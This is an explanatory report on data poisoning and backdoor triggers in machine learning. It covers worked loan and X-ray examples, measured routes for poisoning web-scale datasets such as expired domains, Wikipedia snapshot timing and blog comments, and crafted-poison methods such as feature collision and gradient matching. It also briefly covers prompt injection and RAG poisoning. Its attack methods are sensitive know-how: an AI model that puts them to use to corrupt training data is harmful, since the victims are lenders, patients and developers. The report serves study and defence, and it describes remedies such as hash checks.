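# Data poisoning and backdoor triggers in machine learning, and how often they are reported in finance and healthcare

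## What data poisoning and backdoor triggers are

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a machine learning model's training data to change how the trained model behaves. Poisoning can create a backdoor, a learned rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen output whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model treats other inputs normally. The first known poisoning attack dates from 2006 and misled software that wrote detection signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks. Backdoors came later; for example, *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes a road sign classifier that recognised stop signs correctly unless they had a small sticker on them, in which case it classified them as speed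 limit signs.

### Fitting a model to examples

Two invented models serve as running examples. One predicts from a loan application whether the applicant will repay, and the other predicts from a chest X-ray whether the patient has pneumonia. Developers collect training data, which consists of past cases labeled with the right answer (repaid or defaulted, pneumonia or clear). An algorithm, rather than a person, then finds the decision rule that best reproduces those labels.

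In the notation of Gu and colleagues, a neural network is a function $F_\Theta$, where $\Theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers, the parameters or weights. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the prediction for an input $x_i$ lies from its label $z_i$. Training looks for the parameters with the smallest total loss over all $S$ examples:

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_\Theta \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i)$$

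Only the examples and their labels enter that sum. Training has no other source of truth to check the labels against, so anyone who changes the examples changes which parameters fit best.

As a simplified example, suppose the loan model has a single parameter, a cut-off, and approves anyone whose debt repayments take up less than that share of income. The training data contains ten past borrowers. Those with repayments at 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% of income repaid their loans, and those at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60% defaulted. A cut-off of 35% classifies all ten correctly. An attacker then adds three invented borrowers at 46, 47 and 48%, each labelled "repaid". The old cut-off gets these three wrong, while a cut-off of 49% gets only two wrong, the genuine defaulters at 40 and 45%. The training algorithm, working correctly, therefore chooses 49%, and the bank starts approving people it should refuse.

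### What the attacker wants

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), Cinà, Grosse and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on poisoning and sorted the attacks by aim. NIST's classification draws on theirs.

In an availability attack, the attacker tries to lower the model's overall accuracy until it is unusable. Someone who scatters false outcomes through a bank's loan history could cause its model to refuse good borrowers and accept bad ones among all types of applicants. Swapped labels in an X-ray archive would cause a model trained on it to miss pneumonias and raise false alarms in every kind of patient. This is the most noticeable form of poisoning, and Vassilev and colleagues note that ordinary accuracy monitoring usually reveals it.

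A targeted attack changes the prediction on one chosen input or group of inputs. An attacker could make the loan model approve one particular fraudster or refuse applicants from one particular town. An attacker could also make the X-ray model label one patient's film clear, perhaps because that patient has an insurance claim pending. The attacker does this by poisoning the training data, without altering the application or the film. Overall accuracy hardly changes because nearly everyone else still gets the right result, which is why *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) describes such attacks as harder to detect.

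With a backdoor, the attacker does not have to choose the victims in advance. The loan model approves any application for a sum that ends in 37 cents. The X-ray model labels any X-ray clear if it has a small bright square in one corner. A model learns such a rule easily because the pattern almost never occurs outside the poisoned examples, which all carry the attacker's label. Giving the pattern a heavy weight reduces the loss on those examples and barely changes it on the rest.

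However, the attacker has to act twice, once during training and again when the model is in use, because somebody must put the square on the film. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. This may be a small obstacle to attacking a bank, since applicants fill in their own forms. In a hospital, the attacker would need some way to alter the image between the scanner and the model.

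### What the attacker knows and controls

The weakest attacker can contribute or alter a few examples but cannot control their labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can upload a file to a sharing service but anti-virus tools determine whether it is labeled malicious. The medical equivalent would be a person who supplies images that radiologists then label. This attacker is limited to clean-label attacks, in which every altered example still has a label that looks correct. The attacker changes only the input, often by altering pixels too slightly for a person to see.

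Poisoning is much easier when the attacker controls the labels. A targeted attack can then succeed with only several mislabeled examples that resemble the target, so researchers mostly study targeted attacks in the harder, clean-label setting. Flipping labels to ruin a model's accuracy is also simple and requires no knowledge of the model, but the attacker may have to flip the labels in a large share of the data.

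*Diversity Matters* (2026), a paper on choosing which examples to poison, precisely defines an attacker with this much control. The attacker can see the published training set of $N$ examples and may alter at most $B = \lfloor rN \rfloor$ of them, where $r$ is the poisoning rate. With 50,000 examples and a rate of 1%, the attacker may alter up to 500. The attacker adds the trigger to the chosen examples and changes their labels to the target, without knowing the design of the victim's model or how the victim will train it.

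In the most extreme case, the attacker runs the training. Gu and colleagues considered a customer who sends data and a network design to an outside contractor and gets parameters back. The customer tests the model on validation data held back for the purpose and accepts it if accuracy reaches an agreed level. A dishonest contractor may add examples, change the training settings or write the parameters by hand. The backdoored model passes because the validation data contain no triggers. Cinà and colleagues note that an availability attack would fail here, since the customer would reject an inaccurate model. A related risk arises when a developer downloads a pretrained model, which has had its first training on a very large body of data, and fine-tunes it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set, because an attacker can poison the data at either stage.

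Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they control. A white-box attacker knows the data, the model's design and the training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing of these, and usually builds a stand-in model on similar data, designs the poison against it and hopes that the effect carries over. Most realistic cases lie between the two. Vassilev and colleagues single out one intermediate assumption as important in finance and healthcare, which is that the attacker knows which features the developer computes from raw records before training. White-box experiments help find the worst case, but they don't establish that an outsider could do the same.

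### Measuring an attack

Three quantities recur in nearly every experiment. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that are poisoned; in the toy loan data it was three in thirteen, or 23%. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger; on the ten genuine borrowers it fell from 100% to 80%. The attack success rate, used for backdoors, is the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's chosen output.

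Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, ran a small experiment in which these measures diverged. They trained three common kinds of classifier on 8,000 images of handwritten digits and tested them on 2,000 others. In one condition, they gave a random share of the training images a wrong label. In the other, they put a white three-by-three-pixel square in the corner of some training images and relabelled those images as zero. To measure the attack success rate, they added the same square to test images of other digits and counted how many the model classified as zero. At a poisoning rate of 20%, the results were as follows:

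| Classifier | Accuracy without poisoning | Accuracy with flipped labels | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.1% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |
| Linear support vector machine | 84.0% | 79.1% | 82.9% | 99.6% |
| Random forest | 94.8% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 100% |

The random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was largely unaffected by the flipped labels but fully susceptible to the backdoor, so resistance to one type of poisoning does not indicate resistance to the other. Clean accuracy alone would have given little reason to suspect any of the three backdoored models. At a poisoning rate of 5%, or 400 images, the attack still succeeded at least 98.5% of the time against every classifier. However, these conditions are easy for an attacker because the images are tiny, the trigger is conspicuous, and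 the attacker controls the labels.

Poisoning rates and success rates are not always comparable across papers. In a fine-tuning experiment, the poisoning rate usually refers only to the fine-tuning data, so 1% may be a tiny fraction of all the data the model was trained on. A targeted attack on a single input either succeeds or fails, so a published success rate is an average over many attempts with different targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* argues that this average hides how much harder some targets are than others. For a fraudster trying to get one application approved, the difficulty of that target matters more than the average.

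### Other attacks and accidents

People readily use the word "poisoning" for several other problems with AI systems. The most similar is evasion, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and crafts an input to fool a finished model, for instance by adjusting the pixels of an X-ray until the prediction changes. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, distinguishes poisoning as an attack on the training phase, which corrupts the model itself and so can have lasting effects.

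In theory, a backdoor is clearly different from other model weaknesses, but the difference is harder to see in a suspect model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a multi-year US intelligence research programme that built thousands of backdoored and clean models and challenged teams to tell them apart. False alarms were a major problem. If a patch on an image makes a model fail, the cause may be a planted backdoor, a weakness that evasion can exploit, or bad training.

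Large language models, which generate text, make the terminology more confusing. In prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in text that the model processes during use. These override the developer's instructions but don't change the model's parameters. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model consults a search index before answering, and an attacker who plants a document in that index also leaves the parameters unchanged. A bank's chatbot might then quote a false interest rate, but deleting the document would fix this without retraining. Vassilev and colleagues, in their NIST report, class this attack as control of a resource, separate from control of training data. However, MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI, has an entry called "RAG Poisoning", which Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, file under prompt injection. Reese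 and colleagues discuss poisoned knowledge bases under backdoors. This report follows NIST and does not count poisoned knowledge bases as data poisoning.

Tampering with a model's weights, usually called model poisoning, also falls outside the definition, even when it produces a backdoor. It can happen when a supplier ships a maliciously altered model. It can also happen in federated learning, where participants such as hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of patient records, if one participant sends a malicious update. Searching the training data may not reveal the attack.

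Data can also be bad without anyone tampering with it. Records contain typing errors, outdated diagnoses and duplicate customers, and models pick up misleading shortcuts from examples that no one has altered. Reese and colleagues call some of these shortcuts "natural" trojans and give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds. An X-ray model could go wrong in the same way if the portable scanner used for the sickest patients left a mark on every film. An outsider who noticed the mark might exploit it like a trigger, even though no one had poisoned the data.

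Even specialists group these attacks differently. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a review of the field, puts data poisoning in the same family as harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks (attempts to get a finished model past its safety rules). A security manager who ticks "data poisoning" on a questionnaire could mean almost any of these, so a figure such as the 26% of organisations that one survey counted as victims may include several kinds of attack.

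### Why finance and healthcare, and what counts as evidence

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) names healthcare and finance among the critical domains where growing use of AI has raised security concerns. An attacker can profit directly from a wrongly approved loan, and a wrongly cleared X-ray can delay treatment. The errors may also take a long time to surface. A bank, for example, learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years. Researchers have developed poisoning attacks on tabular records of the kind both sectors keep.

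Such experiments grant the attacker some access and measure what follows, whereas a count of incidents depends on whether anyone obtained that access, used it and got caught. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process, though they list documented cases against chatbots, spam filters and malware detectors. Reese and colleagues state that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild", and tests of models from public repositories with the programme's detection methods had identified no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. These findings are evidence against backdoors already being common, but the evidence is limited because a competent backdoor leaves accuracy on clean data almost unchanged, so the model's owner may have no reason to look for one.

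## Measurements of who can alter training data

A few studies have measured whether an outsider could access a real supply of training data, instead of assuming it. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten image datasets and Wikipedia, and found that a person with little money and no inside contacts could have altered part of each. They changed no data themselves. Their figures describe 2022 and 2023, and the publishers of several datasets have since responded.

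### Buying expired domains

Publishers often distribute a large image dataset as a list of web addresses, each with a caption, because storing hundreds of terabytes of pictures is expensive and copying them raises privacy and copyright problems. Anyone who wants to train on such a dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites, sometimes years after the publisher compiled the list.

In the meantime, some of those websites change hands. When an owner stops paying rent on a domain name, anyone can take it over and put different pictures at the listed addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards receives the new pictures. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the later downloader see different data at the same address. The attacker cannot change the captions, because they are part of the list.

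To estimate how much was for sale, they looked up every domain in the datasets from two data centres in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. The results for six of the datasets were:

| Dataset | Released | Images | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
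| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images, by buying expired domains for $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but COYO-700M already had expired domains when it was released because its publishers had taken nearly a year to collect it.

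A swapped picture affects only people who download the dataset later. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, logged every request, and replied with an error message. They counted a visitor as downloading the dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the listed addresses that the researchers controlled, and at least half of the visitor's requests to their domains were for those addresses. By this measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads over six months.

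They also tested whether so little data would be enough. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced pictures whose captions already contained a chosen word, such as "apple", with a single unrelated picture, then trained an image-recognition model on the altered dataset. With 1,000 replacements per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, the model gave the chosen wrong label to six of ten target pictures. Buying the domains for all ten targets would have cost at most $1,000.

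Anyone who buys an expired domain can change the pictures it serves, but measurements of access cannot show whether anyone has done so. Carlini and colleagues therefore also searched for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one such domain among those with more than ten images in CC3M, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed in some way by August 2022. The researchers inspected only a few thousand of the 4.2 million domains involved and found nothing malicious.

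The remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file that comes out differently if anyone alters the file. The publisher lists the hash of each picture, and the downloader discards any picture whose hash does not match. Conference reviewers objected that the attack works only where this standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that it was missing from every large dataset of the past decade, and that three more datasets had appeared without it since they first released their paper.

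Six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, now come with hashes. Carlini and colleagues also added an option to check hashes to the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Because of their study, the non-profit research group that publishes the LAION datasets calculated hashes for LAION-5B, its largest list, in March 2023. LAION (2024) reused them for a new edition without known links to suspected child abuse images. However, a hash only confirms that a picture has not changed since the dataset's publisher calculated the hash, so it does not protect against an earlier swap.

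Checking hashes also shrinks the dataset, which may be why it remains optional in some cases. Of CC3M's 3.3 million original pictures, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched their hashes, so a developer who requires a match loses two thirds of the dataset. Most of the mismatches were probably harmless, since a picture's hash changes even if a website only resizes it.

### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

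Wikipedia's editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots, complete copies of the site that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes at regular intervals. If the copying software reaches an article between a malicious edit and its reversal, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for deliberately timing an edit so that a snapshot captures it.

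In 2022 the software copied English Wikipedia twice a month. Each run took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article copied seven hours into one run was likely to be copied about seven hours into the next. Carlini and colleagues found that an attacker could usually time an edit to within an hour of the copy. They also found that about 32% of reversals over 18 months of past edits had taken longer than an hour.

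An attempt fails if the edit comes after the copy, or so long before it that an editor reverts it first. They estimated the share of attempts that would succeed as

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \bigl(1 - r_i(a)\bigr)\bigl(1 - l_i(a)\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the set of articles and $a$ is how far the attacker shifts each edit from the predicted copying time. The term $r_i(a)$ is the probability that an editor reverts the edit to article $i$ before the copy, and $l_i(a)$ is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the edit comes too late for four articles out of ten, and that editors have a 75% chance of catching each of the other six in time. The result is 6 × 0.25 / 10, or 15%. With the real data, the best choice of $a$ gave 6.5%.

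This estimate is cautious about timing, because it assumes the case least favourable to the attacker wherever timing is uncertain. But it leaves out account bans and limits on how fast anyone can edit, and Carlini and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker would reach such rates. They did not test the attack with real edits because they thought doing so would be unethical. Of 35 Wikipedias in other languages, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

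They recommended copying the articles in random order, or delaying each snapshot while trusted editors review recent changes. They estimated that a one-day wait would let editors catch 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait.

Wikimedia has since changed its process, apparently for other reasons. It dropped the mid-month snapshot and began to replace its old files with new exports, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026), an engineering ticket that doesn't mention poisoning. According to the Foundation's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the software writes the new exports from a stored table of page histories. The 2022 timing method may therefore not work on them. But the old system still produces the file that contains only current articles and related pages,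 so that file may still be vulnerable.

Some large developers may not depend on the public snapshots. In January 2026 Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial data service, announced partnerships with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity.

### Posting text on other people's websites

Wikipedia makes up a tiny part of a modern language model's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger target, the comment sections of ordinary websites, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, and estimated how often an attacker's comment would reach the finished training data.

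About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Graf and colleagues replaced these comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages, without posting anything online, and ran the copies through the software that prepared Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset. The inserted text survived on 71.9% of the pages when the software extracted plain text. Filters for language, quality and other properties then kept 5.5% of those pages. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13% of all the pages, or roughly one in 750.

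Graf and colleagues compare this with Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, which is 0.067% of documents. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages, most of which the filters discard, while the second is a share of the finished dataset. Even so, attackers seem to be able to poison more of the data through comments than through Wikipedia, where altering 6.5% of articles would affect only about 0.004% of Dolma 3. In experiments, 250 documents have been enough to plant a backdoor. At 0.13%, placing that many would take attempts on about 190,000 pages.

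The real figure could be lower because a page that displays comments may no longer accept them, or may block automated posting in ways that a stored copy doesn't reveal. Other developers also use different filters. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on many websites, but the crawler saves pages before the advertisements load, so that text doesn't reach the training data.

Website owners can also alter training data, and some serve junk to AI companies' crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested Iocaine, a program that traps crawlers in a maze of generated pages. A crawl of an ordinary site ended after 395 requests, while a crawl of an Iocaine site still had 5,053 addresses waiting when it reached the researchers' limit of 1,500 requests. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this text ends up in commercial models, because AI companies don't publish what their crawlers fetch or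 what they store.

### Feedback, labels, suppliers and insiders

A bank or hospital that trains a model on its own records avoids the risk from expired domains and blog comments, but other people can still write to its data. Zhao and colleagues list open datasets, outside data vendors and shared training among the routes for poisoning, but don't measure how many people could use them. The evidence on these routes is therefore mostly reasoning about who has access to what.

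Users contribute data whenever a developer retrains a model on recent cases. In the loan example, applicants supply part of every new record, but they can't easily control the label. The attack described earlier needed records of borrowers with repayments at 46 to 48% of income and the label "repaid". An outsider could not create these records by applying for loans, because the bank, with its cut-off at 35%, would reject such applicants and never learn whether they would have repaid. A customer has more influence over a card fraud model if the bank uses complaints as labels, since disputing a genuine purchase then adds a false fraud label. Language models can be even more exposed when developers train them on users' ratings, because the same person writes the request and rates the answer.

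Some developers pay large numbers of online workers to label data. If an attacker runs 10% of the accounts and each X-ray goes to one random worker, the attacker labels about 10% of the X-rays. If each X-ray goes to three workers and the majority decides, the attacker needs to control at least two of the three accounts, which happens for about 3% of X-rays (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%). This assumes that the honest workers agree. If they disagree about a doubtful X-ray, a single false vote could decide the label.

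Public repositories let developers download datasets and pretrained models that strangers have uploaded. PubFig and FaceScrub already came with hashes as a safeguard before Carlini and colleagues began their study, but among six popular download programs for each dataset, only one checked them. Poison can also spread between datasets, since developers often build smaller datasets from parts of larger ones. Users of a pretrained model may have no access to its training data, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it relies on.

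A data vendor that supplies 2% of a bank's loan records can poison at most 2% of them, but it may control both the borrowers' details and the outcomes in that share. An employee who can edit the whole database could poison any share of it. Carlini and colleagues left insiders out of their study by assuming that everyone who maintains or distributes a dataset is honest. A hospital could at least count the accounts with permission to edit its image archive, which an outside researcher cannot do.

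In federated learning, a central server combines model updates that participating hospitals or banks send instead of their records. If five hospitals have 10,000 X-rays each, one of them could poison up to 20% of the total by relabeling all its films. The others could not inspect those films, which never leave that hospital. Zhao and colleagues note that this makes attacks harder to detect and trace. But the members are few and know each other's identities, unlike people who post comments on the web.

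### Web text compared with internal records

The table below compares a model trained on web text with the loan and X-ray models. The bank and hospital entries are based on how such organisations typically collect data, though practice varies.

| | Web text model | Bank's loan model | Hospital's X-ray model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can write to the data | Website owners, commenters, Wikipedia editors | Applicants, staff, credit data suppliers | Scanner operators, staff, image suppliers, partner hospitals |
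| Who assigns the labels | The author of the text | The bank's repayment records | Radiologists |
| How long poison stays in | As long as developers reuse old copies of the web | Until the record is too old to use and the bank retrains | Until someone corrects the archive and the hospital retrains |

Control over labels may be the most important difference between poisoning a language model and poisoning a model trained on loan applications or X-rays. A language model learns by predicting the next word, which serves as the label, so anyone who can add text controls both the input and the label. An outsider who tampers with a loan application or an X-ray usually controls only the input and is therefore limited to clean-label attacks.

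If a website deletes a malicious comment, the comment remains in any web scan that captured it, and developers can keep training on that scan. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Common Crawl has published every scan since 2008 as an open archive, which now contains 194.9 billion page captures. Graf and colleagues point out that a developer who finds the poison may still have to retrain the model from scratch.

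A bank that retrains its loan model every year on the last five years of loans would use a false record in up to five successive models before the record ages out. If the bank finds the record sooner, it can delete it and retrain, which takes little computation for a small model. A hospital may keep X-rays in its training archive much longer because old films of rare conditions remain useful, and a wrong label can stay there until a radiologist happens to look at the film again.

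## Theory and experiments on lowered accuracy and single wrong predictions

An attacker who can write to training data still has to decide what to write. The attacker cannot set the model's parameters directly, and instead needs examples that lead the victim's own training to the wrong ones. Researchers express this as an optimisation problem with two levels:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{C}} A(\Theta^*_P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Theta^*_P \in \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{(x,z) \in D \cup P} \mathcal{L}(F_\Theta(x), z)$$

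The right-hand side is the earlier training formula, with the attacker's examples $P$ added to the genuine examples $D$. It gives $\Theta^*_P$, the parameters $\Theta$ with the smallest total loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the combined examples. On the left, the attacker chooses $P$ to maximise $A$, a score for the trained model. $\mathcal{C}$ is the range of options open to the attacker, such as sets of at most 500 examples whose labels all look correct.

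In an availability attack, $A$ is the model's total loss on ordinary cases. In a targeted attack, $A = -\mathcal{L}(F_{\Theta^*_P}(x_t), z_p)$, where $x_t$ is the target and $z_p$ is the wrong label the attacker wants. The minus sign is there because a small loss means the model gives that label.

The problem is hard because the attacker can only score a candidate $P$ by working out what training on it would produce. This is easy for very simple models, but attackers have to approximate it for large neural networks.

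### A small example

Suppose the X-ray model uses a single number, a score for how cloudy the lungs look. The training data contains 100 clear films with an average score of 2 and 100 pneumonia films with an average of 8. Training calculates the two averages and puts the threshold halfway between them, at 5. The model labels a film clear if its score is below the threshold.

An attacker adds ten films with a score of 20, all labelled "clear", so 10 of the 210 films, or 4.8%, are poisoned. The average score of the "clear" films rises to (100 × 2 + 10 × 20) / 110 = 3.64, and the threshold rises to (3.64 + 8) / 2 = 5.82.

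Only films that score between 5 and 5.82 change label, from pneumonia to clear. If the genuine scores in each group also follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the share of pneumonias that the model misses rises from 6.7% to 13.8%, while the share of healthy patients with a false alarm falls from 6.7% to 2.8%. If the two groups are equally large, the overall error rate rises from 6.7% to just 8.3%. A hospital that monitors only overall accuracy could therefore overlook a doubling of missed pneumonias.

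The attacker could also use the ten films for a targeted attack. If each has a score of $v$, the threshold is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{200 + 10v}{110} + 8\right)$$

The attacker needs a $v$ slightly above 24 to get a patient with a score of 6 labelled clear. If the hospital's software rejects scores above 10, the attacker can raise the threshold only to 5.36, so the attack on this patient fails.

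### Flipping labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes only the labels. This attack is usually weaker because the inputs remain realistic. Relabelling ten typical pneumonia films, each with a score of 8, as clear would move the threshold in the example only to 5.27.

Early research concentrated on support vector machines, which separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) proposed a correction to make these classifiers more robust to flipped labels. *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, 2012) treated choosing which labels to flip as an optimisation problem with a fixed budget, and found that the chosen flips significantly degraded the classifiers.

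Random flips require no such calculation. Khan and Abusaqer, whose results for handwritten digits at a 20% poisoning rate appear above, also tested lower rates and repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. Without poisoning, accuracy on the clothing was 83.0% for logistic regression, 76.7% for the linear support vector machine and 84.6% for the random forest. The table gives the accuracy lost to flipped labels, in percentage points:

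| Classifier | Digits, 5% | Digits, 10% | Digits, 20% | Clothing, 5% | Clothing, 10% | Clothing, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Linear support vector machine | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
| Random forest | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

Even with a fifth of the labels wrong, no classifier lost more than about seven points of accuracy. One likely reason is that random errors largely cancel out. With ten classes, a 20% flip rate leaves 80% of the sevens correctly labelled and puts only about 2% under each of the nine wrong labels. An attacker who relabelled all of that 20% as ones would probably do more damage to the classification of sevens.

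Khan and Abusaqer ran each condition only once, with a fixed random seed, so the small differences mean little. For example, the random forest classified only ten more clothing test images correctly at 20% than at 5%. The contrast between the random forest and the two linear models is much larger and appears in both datasets, but it may not hold for flips that an attacker chooses deliberately.

### One crafted example in 2012

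An attacker who designs the input as well as the label can do far more with each example. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed this in an attack that many later papers built on. They solved the two-level problem step by step for a single added example $x_c$:

$$\max_{x_c} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - z_k f_{x_c}(x_k)\bigr)$$

Here $x_1, \dots, x_m$ are validation images that the attacker has collected, and $z_k$ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of image $k$. The function $f_{x_c}$ is the support vector machine trained on data that includes $x_c$, and the sign of its output gives the predicted class. An image adds nothing to the sum if the machine classifies it correctly by a large enough margin.

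The attacker copies a genuine image, gives the copy the wrong label and calculates which small change to its pixels would increase the sum fastest. The attacker makes that change, updates the trained machine and repeats the process until the sum stops growing. This works because a slight change to one training example usually shifts the solution of a support vector machine smoothly and predictably.

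Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as sevens and ones, with 100 training images. In the runs they showed, one crafted image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, much more than the same image did with only its label flipped. In one run, the attack gradually straightened a seven labeled "one" until it partly resembled a one.

These were individual runs, and the average effects were smaller. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes an experiment with several crafted images in which the attacker needed to control at least 4–6% of the training data to reach the same error rate. The 2012 attacker also knew all the training data, which Biggio and colleagues called generally unrealistic. They presented the result as a worst case and suggested that a real attacker could use similar data instead.

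### Feature collision

Calculating the effect of each small change is impractical for a large neural network because the attacker would have to trace the change through the entire training run. Later attacks therefore replace the inner problem with an easier one, and they also tend to be clean-label attacks.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploited the way a network summarises images. Its second-to-last layer turns each image into a list of numbers called features, and the last layer uses these to choose a class. The attacker makes an image that looks like one thing to a person but has the features of another:

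$$p = \arg\min_x \; \lVert f(x) - f(t) \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - b \rVert^2$$

The function $f$ gives an image's features, $t$ is the target, and $b$ is a base image from the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target. The first term pulls the features of the poison $p$ towards those of the target. The second term keeps the poison's pixels close to those of the base image, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms.

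In the hospital example, $t$ would be the film of a patient with pneumonia and $b$ a clear film from somebody else. A radiologist sees a clear film and labels it clear. The network learns to label that film's features clear, and since the patient's film has almost the same features, it is likely to get the same label.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested their attack on a common shortcut, in which developers take a pretrained network and train only its last layer for a new task. The task was to distinguish dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each. They targeted 1,099 test images one at a time, adding a single poisoned image to the training data each time, and succeeded every time. Average accuracy on the other test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%.

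This perfect score depended on the experiment's conditions. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warned that 100% success is not generally possible. Their attacker did not know the training data but knew the pretrained network and its parameters, which is plausible if a developer uses a public model.

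A single poison failed when training adjusted all the layers, because the earlier layers learned to distinguish the poison from the target and the two images' features no longer matched. To prevent this, the researchers blended a copy of the target, at 30% opacity, into 50 base images. The attack then made a network classify a bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The 50 poisons made up 0.1% of the training data, CIFAR-10, which is a set of 50,000 tiny colour photographs in ten classes.

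### Gradient matching

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) introduced an attack on networks trained from random parameters, a setting where feature collision works poorly. At each training step, the software calculates a gradient, which shows how the loss changes with each parameter, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

If the attacker could simply insert the target with the wrong label, its gradient would push the network towards the mistake. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, but can alter other images so that their combined gradient points in nearly the same direction. The attacker measures the mismatch as

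$$\mathcal{B} = 1 - \frac{\langle g_t, g_p \rangle}{\lVert g_t \rVert \, \lVert g_p \rVert}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce and $g_p$ is the sum of the gradients from the poisons. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. As a toy case with only two parameters, let $g_t = (1, 0)$ and $g_p = (3, 4)$. The cosine is 3/5, so $\mathcal{B}$ is 0.4. The attacker adjusts the pixels of the poisons, within a limit, to bring $\mathcal{B}$ closer to zero. The victim's training steps then tend to teach the network the wrong label for an image that it has never seen.

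The attacker calculates the gradients on one trained network and hopes they will be similar in the victim's. Geiping and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, a widely used network design, by altering 1% of the images in CIFAR-10 and changing each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack succeeded 90% of the time across ten targets, each tested on eight newly trained networks. Feature collision succeeded only 1.25% of the time in the same framework.

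Developers often crop, shift or mirror training images at random to improve accuracy. In one test, these changes reduced the poisoning attack's success rate from 100% to 32.5%. The rate rose back to 91.25% when the attacker applied similar random changes while making the poisoned images.

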